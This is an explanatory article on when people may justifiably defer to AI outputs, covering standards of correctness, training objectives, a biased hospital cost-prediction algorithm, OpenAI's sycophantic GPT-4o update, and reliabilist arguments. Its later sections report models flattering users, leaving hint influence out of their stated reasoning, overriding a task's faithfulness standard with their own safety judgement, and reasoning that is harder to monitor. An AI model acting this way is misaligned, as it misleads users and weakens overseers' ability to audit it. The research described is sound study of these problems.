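# Deferring to AI outputs: whether relying on them without one's own judgement requires shared standards of correctness

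## What deference is and what a standard of correctness is

Deference to artificial intelligence (AI) means believing or acting on an AI system's output because the system produced it. People defer when they take a chatbot's answer to a tax question as settled, and some professionals now work under instructions that push them to defer too. The subject belongs mostly to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rely on others for knowledge, and it draws on older arguments about when a layperson should believe an expert. Much of the dispute is about whether a person who relies on a system must, in some sense, share its standard for what makes an answer correct.

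Suppose a patient photographs a mole on her forearm and an image-recognition system labels it "malignant". She and her dermatologist both have the photograph and the label, but only he has fifteen years of experience looking at moles. Each must decide whether to accept the label. He has to decide whether to recommend removing the mole, and she has to decide whether to let him remove it.

### Deferring, taking a hint, checking and delegating

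To defer is to believe or act on a source's output because the source gave it, without settling the question by independent judgement. Independent judgement is a view formed from one's own evidence and reasoning, not from the output. The patient who reads the label and books the operation defers. The dermatologist, despite his experience, also defers if he operates because of the label and never forms his own view of the mole.

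He could use the same label in other ways. If it prompts him to look at the mole again under magnification, and the second look decides the matter, he has used the output as a hint. If he sends a tissue sample to a laboratory and believes nothing until the result comes back, he is checking the output. The clinic might also let the system move patients up the waiting list by itself. It would then be delegating an action, which can happen without anyone in the clinic forming a belief about a patient's mole.

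The line between treating an output as a hint and deferring to it is not sharp. A dermatologist who thought a mole was probably harmless may now think it probably malignant, mostly because of the AI's label, while still giving his own view some weight. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip distinguishes giving an expert's word significant weight, which he finds hard to object to, from setting one's own judgement aside entirely, which is far more controversial. People can also start deferring without deciding to, through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it.

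A person who defers can still have evidence for what they believe. Some early defenders of deference to experts described it as believing without evidence, but as Worsnip explains, later writers have mostly given up that description, because the fact that a reliable source asserts something is itself evidence for it. The patient has evidence that her mole is malignant, but she has no way to reach that conclusion without relying on the system.

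### Authorities and defeaters

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than oneself to get at the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, makes this relative to a particular person, domain and time, and also to a particular good, since a source may know more than someone without understanding more. The difference has to be substantial. If one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, Jäger would not normally call the better one an authority for the other. So the same system might be an authority for a patient but not for her dermatologist, and an authority on moles might be useless on rashes. Authority can also lapse. A doctor whose advice was always sound stops being an authority when she prescribes 4,000 pills a day.

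Jäger also distinguishes between being in a better position and being believed to be in one. People could easily believe that a skin-checking app with glowing reviews is in a better position when it isn't. It is disputed whether any machine can be an authority in its own right. Jäger allows that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but he takes the authority of persons to be more fundamental, because persons produced the instruments and theories. Lange (2025) goes further in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" if authority depends on reliability and a superior position, rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate them.

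A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for relying on a source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* uses the example of a widget that looks blue. If the observer then learns that a blue light is shining on it, the widget may still be blue, but its look is no longer a good reason to think so. The same would be true of the patient's photograph if she learned that her bathroom lamp had tinted it. A biopsy that found no cancer would be a different kind of defeater, because it would be direct evidence against the label and not just a reason to doubt the photograph.

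The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the fact that the light is blue from the observer's belief that it is. The distinction matters for people who use systems whose faults they cannot see. If the lamp tinted the photograph and the patient doesn't know it did, she is not unreasonable to accept the label. Many philosophers would say only that she does not know the mole is malignant, even if it is.

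### Three kinds of standard

A standard of correctness is whatever determines whether an output counts as right. The phrase can refer to three things, and people who argue about whether humans and machines "share standards" often have different ones in mind.

An outcome standard is the test of whether an answer is true or successful. For the mole, the test is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. If the pathologist finds melanoma, the label was right, however the system arrived at it.

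A standard of reasoning is the test of what counts as good evidence and good inference in a field. For example, dermatologists checking whether a mole is malignant look for asymmetry, a ragged border, uneven colour and recent growth. A dermatologist who called a mole malignant because the patient was born on a Tuesday would have reasoned badly, even if a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis.

Error priorities concern how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Many systems of this type compute a probability of cancer, and someone has to choose the probability at which the screen shows "malignant". Suppose that this label leads to removal, and that missing a cancer is *k* times as bad as removing a harmless mole. Leaving aside other considerations, "malignant" does less expected harm than "benign" when the probability of cancer, *p*, satisfies *p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* >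 1/(1 + *k*). Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad will therefore set the threshold at 5%, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad will set it at 20%. If the system gives a mole a 12% probability of cancer, the mole is "malignant" by the first threshold and "benign" by the second, even though the two people agree on every fact about it.

A biopsy can't settle which of those thresholds is better. If the probabilities are accurate, 88 of every 100 moles at the 12% level are harmless, so a label of "malignant" there will usually be false by the outcome standard, though it may still be the label a cautious patient would want. Someone skilled at telling which moles are cancerous also has no special insight, from that skill, into how much a scar should count against a missed tumour. Worsnip makes the general point with an epidemiologist, who may know exactly how a virus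 spreads but have no special expertise on how to balance the risk of infection against the harm of isolation.

Two parties can share one kind of standard and differ on the rest. Two dermatologists who trained together may accept the same biopsies and look for the same features, yet one removes twice as many moles because she is more afraid of missing a melanoma. A patient and her doctor may agree about which mistake would be worse, though the patient has no idea what a worrying border looks like. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that laypeople are ordinarily in this position, and that they turn to doctors and engineers precisely because they know they cannot tell good evidence from bad in those fields. The system's and the dermatologist's diagnoses may both be checked against the biopsy, even though the system relies on patterns in the pixels that no textbook describes.

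Two people can share a standard of reasoning without sharing an outcome standard. For example, two specialists might read the same features in the same way, but one counts a growth as malignant if its cells look cancerous, while the other does so only if the growth would have spread when left alone. The second specialist will not treat a biopsy as conclusive.

### Who has to do the sharing

Two parties share a standard of correctness, roughly, when both would accept the same test of whether an output is right. When a patient consults an AI on a phone, it is far from obvious who the other party is.

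The standards in question could be those of the system itself. A mole classifier has a threshold, and its developers trained it until its labels matched the ones they supplied, so in a thin sense it has error priorities and an outcome standard built in. It is less clear whether it has a standard of reasoning or only a procedure that yields labels. A dermatologist can recognise that he jumped to a conclusion and withdraw it for that reason. Whether anything in a trained classifier corresponds to this is an open question, and anyone who says deference requires shared standards of reasoning with the system needs to address it.

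The developers are easier to picture as the other party, because they chose the labels and the threshold and could be asked why. Sharing a standard with them would mean that the patient, or her doctor, could endorse those choices, and she cannot presume that this is so. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats those who build and deploy decision-making systems as agents of the public, to varying degrees, who may serve their own interests at the public's expense. A firm that feared lawsuits over missed cancers more than complaints about scars might set a threshold that few patients would have picked.

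Most patients will never compare thresholds with a developer, but a body of experts, such as a regulator, hospital committee or professional society, may do it for them. The patient then relies on the system because she relies on the body, as she already does with her medicines. Worsnip observes that public status is easy to recognise but does not guarantee reliability, and that verifying a record of reliability requires some independent way of knowing the truth. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) gives a further example from the history of government. Rulers who could not survey a whole population brought in officials to do it, and the officials' own workings then became hard to see. Similarly, a patient who cannot inspect the classifier can seldom inspect the committee that approved it, although the committee can ask questions she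 would not think of and demand answers.

### Opacity of the process and opacity of the standard

A system is opaque when its users, and often its developers, cannot tell how it reached its output or by what standard. Much of the philosophical work on opacity goes back to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. He defined a process as opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves unclear which elements are relevant. A scientist may well know something about every step of a simulation when it is divided into a few large steps, but it is doubtful that every step matters when the steps are single additions. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.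 On this definition opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for a mole classifier, since its makers know a good deal about it and its users know very little.

Opacity varies in whom it affects and what causes it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, from the "standard" opacity of machine learning, which also affects experts. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users who lack the skill to interrogate it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell's list of sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. A network with millions of connections would remain hard to follow even if a court order lifted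 the secrecy around it.

All of this can be true of people too. Schliesser notes that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys' sense. People also have limited access to their own brain processes. A dermatologist who says that a mole "just looks wrong" may be unable to say much more about why.

For the question of shared standards, the most important distinction is between an opaque process and an opaque standard. Beisbart discusses climate simulations, whose process is opaque because they run far too many computations for anyone to check by hand. Scientists can still state the standard for a correct run, which is that its results approximately solve the model's equations. Now imagine a clinic that scores moles with a one-page table of points. Any patient could follow the process by doing the addition, but the standard is opaque because the clinic will not disclose who chose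 the points or which mistake the cut-off is meant to avoid.

Standards can stay hidden because someone chooses to hide them. Cofone and Strandburg call this deliberate opacity, and they argue that commentators often overstate the importance of technical opacity. Even when a system is inscrutable, its developer can disclose its objectives, what its training data are like and how its mistakes are distributed. For the mole classifier, such disclosures could reveal a good deal about its outcome standard and error priorities, even if how it gets from pixels to label remained unknown. They would reveal much less about the standard of reasoning, because that standard applies to how the classifier reaches the label.

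### The question and five answers to it

Lange holds that human experts work within a shared framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasoning, even when the experts are opaque about particular judgements. Many AI systems, he says, do not. If he is right, the comparison with ordinary trust in doctors may fail in the respect that matters. The question is whether justified deference to an AI output requires the person who defers, or someone acting on their behalf, to share a standard of correctness with the system or its developers, and if so, which kind of standard.

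One view is that a person may defer to an AI system that has been right often enough on similar cases, whether or not she shares its way of reasoning. Some add that the system's verdict should then replace her own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. Others reply that she should treat the output as one reason, perhaps a very strong one, and weigh it with what she already knows. A more demanding view is that deference requires shared standards of reasoning, so that she, or experts on her behalf, could recognise the system's grounds as good. Some writers focus on values instead and hold that deference requires agreement on which errors matter most. Others reject the comparison with experts because they see AI systems as instruments, like thermometers, and think any real deference is to the people who build, test and vouch for them.

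## Where an AI system's standard of correctness comes from

An AI system's standard of correctness usually comes from the examples its developers choose and the way they score its answers, rather than from a rule they write down. Training then adjusts the system to improve its scores. Anyone who wants to know whether she shares the system's standard has to look at those choices and at whether training had the effect the developers intended.

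### Training a classifier

The developers of a mole classifier first choose a target, the thing the system will predict. They may want it to predict whether a mole is cancerous, but training requires a recorded value for every photograph, so they have to rely on what somebody has recorded. These recorded values, called labels, serve as the ground truth, meaning that training treats them as correct. The developers could take the labels from biopsy reports, but doctors mostly biopsy moles that already worry them. To cover ordinary moles as well, the developers might ask dermatologists to label photographs by eye. The system would then learn to predict what a dermatologist would say about a photograph, which may differ from what a pathologist would find under a microscope.

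Next comes the loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction. Let *y* be 1 if the label is "malignant" and 0 if it is "benign", and let *p* be the probability of malignancy that the system gives. A common choice of penalty is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the label is "malignant", the penalty is about 0.11 for a prediction of 90% and about 2.12 for a prediction of 12%. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average penalty over many photographs. If 12 of every 100 photographs of a certain kind are labelled "malignant", the average penalty for those photographs is lowest when the prediction is exactly 12%. Training therefore moves predictions towards the frequency of the labels, whether or not the labels are true. If the people who made the labels missed half the cancers of some type, a perfectly trained system would report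 half the real risk, and the penalty would not reveal the error.

Error priorities usually enter through the cut-off, but developers can also put them into the loss. If they multiply the penalty for missed cancers by 19, the lowest average penalty for the same photographs comes at *p* = 0.72. A patient who saw "72%" would be seeing a number that combines a 12% chance of cancer with someone's opinion of how bad it is to miss one.

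### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined from the inside an algorithm in which the choice of labels caused serious harm. American health systems used it to find patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but insurance claims record spending rather than need. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, therefore took one year of a patient's claims and predicted their total medical costs for the next.

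At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

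The scores did, however, predict cost about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

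The researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label the algorithms learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With that label, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower. The study's abstract reports a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in health closed. The rise therefore measures the size of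 the disparity rather than the effect of a new label.

A hospital that checked this algorithm's predictions against costs would have found that it performed well. Using cost as a label was common across the industry, so the outcome standard was not hidden. The mistake was to read "high risk" as "very ill". Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

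### Training a language model

A chatbot's standard is harder to describe, because developers train the system in stages and each stage scores something different. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The labels are whatever people happened to write. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models therefore track plausibility and not truth, since they draw true and false continuations from the same probability distribution.

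This seems right as a description of the first stage's objective, since a model that completes a popular myth in the usual way gets a low penalty. It is less convincing as a claim about everything a trained model can do. A system that has learned some arithmetic can more easily predict the last line of a worked sum, and later stages of training can reward correct answers directly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these later stages at that company. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using various reward signals, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

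One kind of reward signal comes from human preferences. Raters see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* so that the scores predict the choices:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the two scores are equal, raters should split evenly, and if A's score is one point higher, about 73% should choose A. Conversely, if 60% of raters choose A, its score should be about 0.41 higher than the alternative's.

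The reward model therefore rewards responses for being chosen by raters. A true answer scores higher than a false one only if raters recognise it as true and prefer it for that reason. If they can't check either answer, the one that reads better will probably win. The score also reflects how often people prefer a response, not how much depends on it. If 60% of raters reject one response because they notice a dangerous dose, and 60% reject another because they dislike a clumsy sentence, the two faults lower the scores equally. Developers can instruct raters to treat dangerous errors as decisive, but the priorities among errors then come from the instructions and how raters apply them.

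For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program that compares a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This gives the model an explicit outcome standard, though a weak set of tests gives a weak standard. It does not by itself provide a standard of reasoning, because a model that makes two errors that cancel out still receives the full reward. Developers can also score the intermediate steps, but someone then has to decide what makes a step good.

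Most questions about health, tax or family disputes have no such program. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have extended reward learning to these questions by giving a "judge" language model a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for questions about moles might award three points for recommending a doctor when a mole has changed and deduct two for reassurance that a photograph can't support. This puts some error priorities in writing, so a dermatologist could object to them. But the judge still has to decide whether a sentence counts as reassurance, and that decision depends on its own training. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the safety report for one of Anthropic's models, raises a similar worry that because the evaluating models come largely from the same family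 as the model under test, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI tentatively attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

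OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied heavily on whether people approved of the answers, and approval was part of what had made the model sycophantic. The trained model behaved this way even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

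The GPT-4o update is awkward for the view that sharing a standard with a system makes deference safer. The update seems to have moved the model closer to what users approved of, and it made the model a worse source for them. One could reply that a thumbs-up is nobody's considered standard of correctness. A woman who clicks it after reading that her business plan is brilliant would not say, on reflection, that an answer is right because it pleases her. This reply seems largely correct, but it also means that developers cannot simply infer people's standards from their reactions.

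### How a standard stays hidden

Sometimes the standard is secret. Obermeyer and colleagues note that widely used algorithms are typically proprietary, so independent researchers usually have to infer how they work from the outside. Their study was unusual because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. Disclosure can remedy this kind of secrecy, as Cofone and Strandburg argue.

In other cases the developer has no written standard to disclose. Training favoured agreement without anyone at OpenAI needing to write "agree with the user". Even if the company published every click, reward signal and weight behind the April update, a reader might not find a sentence that states the standard the model ended up with.

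A system can also learn something other than what its developers wrote down. In shortcut learning, a system learns to rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found an error that fits this description, although they do not present it as shortcut learning. They gave Google's language model Gemma-3-27B a script containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, "max". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only one of 30.

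Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic. The names would have been a good guide in most programs, which is presumably why a test on ordinary code could miss the problem. Google could not have disclosed this unless someone there had already discovered it. Karvonen and colleagues discovered it by changing the prompt and counting the results, which cost roughly one or two dollars per investigation.

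### Whether a system's explanation reveals its standard

An easier way to find out what standard an AI system applies is to ask it, but its explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint in a question, seeing whether the answer changes to match, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

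*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. The main count excluded one hint that only reordered the options. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and another language model judged whether the reasoning behind each acknowledged the hint.

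| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

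The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. A different automated method put the overall rate at 82.6%, which still leaves about one in six influenced answers with no acknowledgement. Young did not check either method against hand-made labels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

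People who defer to a chatbot often read only its final answer, which is less likely than its reasoning to mention the hint. In a cruder keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion analysis of the same data with a slightly different count, found that the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4% of 10,506 cases.

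A model that mentions a hint also discloses much less than one that states its standard of correctness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides more relevant evidence, from tasks in which a model should stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts on one set of sources, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation before giving an unfaithful output. This looks responsible to someone who sees only the reasoning. A reader also needs the original instruction to tell that the model has replaced the standard the task called for with a judgement about safety. GPT-4o's typical failure was an override that did not appear in its reasoning.

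However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. If a model can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps, those steps are probably a better guide to how it reached its answer than three sentences justifying a choice it could have made at once. The hint experiments mostly used questions where a model could take the hint and skip the work, so they may understate how informative reasoning is on harder problems.

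Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a system has special access to what drives its answers, even if it doesn't normally report it. They trained two small language models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted its behaviour just as well, so the experiment found no evidence of special access. They also gave an outside model three tools that read a network's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Tools that examine the network's connections might do better. For now, the more dependable way to learn what an answer depends on is to change the input and run the system again. A patient with a phone could do this in a small way but is unlikely to do it well.

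Developers have become more cautious about models' stated reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. It still concluded that auditing methods need to go beyond reading the chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, are similarly cautious about tools for examining a model's internals, because developers often use them on questions where nothing else can confirm the result.

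The written reasoning may also become less informative as designs change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. The experts mainly feared that Astra would set a precedent that could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning steps no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

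## The view that a proven record is enough

If an AI system's explanations are a poor guide to its standard of correctness, one response is to judge the system by its results instead. Philosophers call this approach reliabilist. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process.

### Experts whom laypeople cannot follow

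The argument starts from human experts. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons for a belief if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. In a passage that Ross builds on, he describes a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim and is not competent to do it. She cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand how it supports the claim. Hardwig thinks her belief can still be rational, and that rationality sometimes requires her not to think for herself.

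His reason is that if he tried to work everything out alone, he would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs", a line quoted in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*.

The argument applies less clearly to AI. Hardwig's layperson relies on the expert's having good reasons, and a mole classifier may have nothing that counts as a good reason. The reliabilist can reply that the layperson never uses the expert's reasons herself. They matter to her only because they make the expert likely to be right, which a good record shows more directly. This seems mostly right about the layperson, but it leaves out the expert's colleagues, who can examine those reasons and catch mistakes before they reach her.

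### Ross's blueprint for opaque AI

Ross argues that people want transparency in AI mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness. A patient trusts her doctor because medical boards test and license doctors, and can take the licence away. If she fully understood the doctor's reasoning, she would not need to trust the doctor. For a diagnostic tool, Ross thinks trustworthiness depends on its accuracy, on whether small changes to the input cause errors, and on whether its data were broad and representative. Institutions could in principle establish all of this even if the tool stays opaque.

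She adapts Hardwig's conditions into three tests for using opaque AI where the consequences are serious:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the scale intended for the opaque model.
2. Transparent models could not practically do it.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

The benefits of success must also outweigh both the cost of failure and the cost of leaving the task undone.

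These tests are stricter than Hardwig's. His conditions concern what the layperson cannot do, while Ross also asks whether something more transparent could do the job. If a one-page table of points identified melanomas as well and as quickly as the classifier does, the clinic should use the table. Ross accepts that many current uses of opaque AI may fail her first test.

The blueprint's weakest part is AI's track record. People trust medical boards partly because the boards have a long record of certifying competent doctors, and Ross concedes that AI's past is "short and checkered". She tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs instead of years. That measure fails because an epoch is one pass through the training data, and repeated passes over the same photographs add no new patients. Too many passes can even make a model worse at handling new patients.

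### Medicine that works before anyone understands it

Some critics ask for more than a proven record. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes a demand that a system, or the expert who relies on it, justify each recommendation by the principles of the field, showing how it follows from a causal model.

London replies that medicine often fails this test. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors who prescribed it in 1950 were not irresponsible, because they had ample evidence that it worked. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to produce and verify a result can matter more than being able to explain it.

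The comparison with aspirin is partly fair, but aspirin had advantages that a classifier lacks. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every country, and human bodies change slowly. The photographs given to a mole classifier change whenever phone makers release a new camera or a clinic opens in a different city.

The evidence for medical AI has also tended to be weaker than the evidence from drug trials. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a doctoral thesis that defends the use of opaque models, reports that most studies of medical imaging tested models on previously collected data, and few tested them on patients from another region or period. Mishra cites a 2019 analysis that pooled 25 studies with outside test data and compared sensitivity, the share of diseased cases correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified.

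| Comparison | Sensitivity: models / people | Specificity: models / people |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 studies | 88.6% / 79.4% | 93.9% / 88.1% |
| Only studies that gave both the same cases | 85.7% / 79.4% | 93.5% / 87.5% |
| Best model and best human result in each study | 87.0% / 86.4% | 92.5% / 90.5% |

The models' lead shrinks as the comparison gets fairer and nearly disappears against the best doctors. Models have improved a great deal since 2019, so these figures are weak evidence of whether models or doctors are better now. But they show how much a claim of superiority depends on how researchers compiled the record.

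### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) restates computational reliabilism, a version of this view that he has developed since 2013, first for computer simulations. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, whether or not the person can inspect how the system works. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

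Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. This is different from a good track record. A clock stopped at twelve may have a perfect record if people consult it only at noon, but it has no such propensity.

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people need signs of it. Durán sorts these "reliability indicators" into three types:

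- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, checks against independent data, and how well similar methods have worked before.
- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the developers drew on expert knowledge and built established concepts and theories into the system.
- **Social construction of reliability** concerns how a community receives the outputs, including whether others can replicate them and whether they fit what the field already accepts.

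His example of the social type is BenevolentAI, a system that picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Another researcher warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and the debate helped settle when doctors could rely on the system's suggestion.

Durán adds the second and third types because he thinks that accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC is strictly the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from the first group above a random one from the second. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random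 labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is, because its categories have no connection with legal, psychological or social-scientific accounts of crime.

A strict reliabilist will find it hard to fault the network for its distance from criminology, which should not matter if the network really would identify criminals 95% of the time in any ordinary population. The natural reply is that the network would not be that accurate, and that its distance from criminology is a good reason to expect it to fail on new faces. On this reading, the indicators are evidence of how often the system will be right. But if an output needs the backing of accepted theory however often the system is right, computational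 reliabilism also depends on a standard of reasoning. Durán does not choose between these readings. He also gives no general rule for weighing conflicting indicators, so a hospital choosing between a more accurate classifier and one better grounded in dermatology would have to decide for itself.

### Letting the system's verdict replace one's own

Even if the classifier's reliability is not in doubt, the patient still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that a legitimate authority's directives replace a person's own reasons for acting, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. Lange describes a version for machines, "AI Preemptionism", which holds that when a recognised artificial authority gives an output within its domain, the user should let it replace her own reasons for and against the claim rather than add it to them. Lange rejects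 this in favour of weighing the output with other reasons, but he fairly presents the argument that if a source is reliably more accurate than the user, any compromise between its view and hers risks making her less accurate.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 90% of cases and a user does so in 70%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average:

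| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 63 | 7 |
| **User wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The user and the system disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those, or about 79%. If the user always defers, she is right in 90 cases. If she sides with herself in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right in 63 + 17 = 80 cases, ten fewer.

Real errors are seldom independent, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Deferring gives 90% accuracy however the errors overlap. In every 100 cases, the system is right in 20 more disagreements than the user, because their scores differ by 20 points. She can be right in at most ten, since the system makes only ten mistakes. If she is right in all ten, the system is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%. If she catches fewer of its mistakes, its share is larger.

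To beat 90%, the user has to pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. She might manage this if she has information the system lacks, for example that the dark patch in the photograph is ink. Lange worries that people who use an opaque system with an impressive record will assume it already accounts for such information. A preemptionist could allow an exception for information that clearly never reached the system, but the user would then have to use enough of her own judgement to notice when the exception applies.

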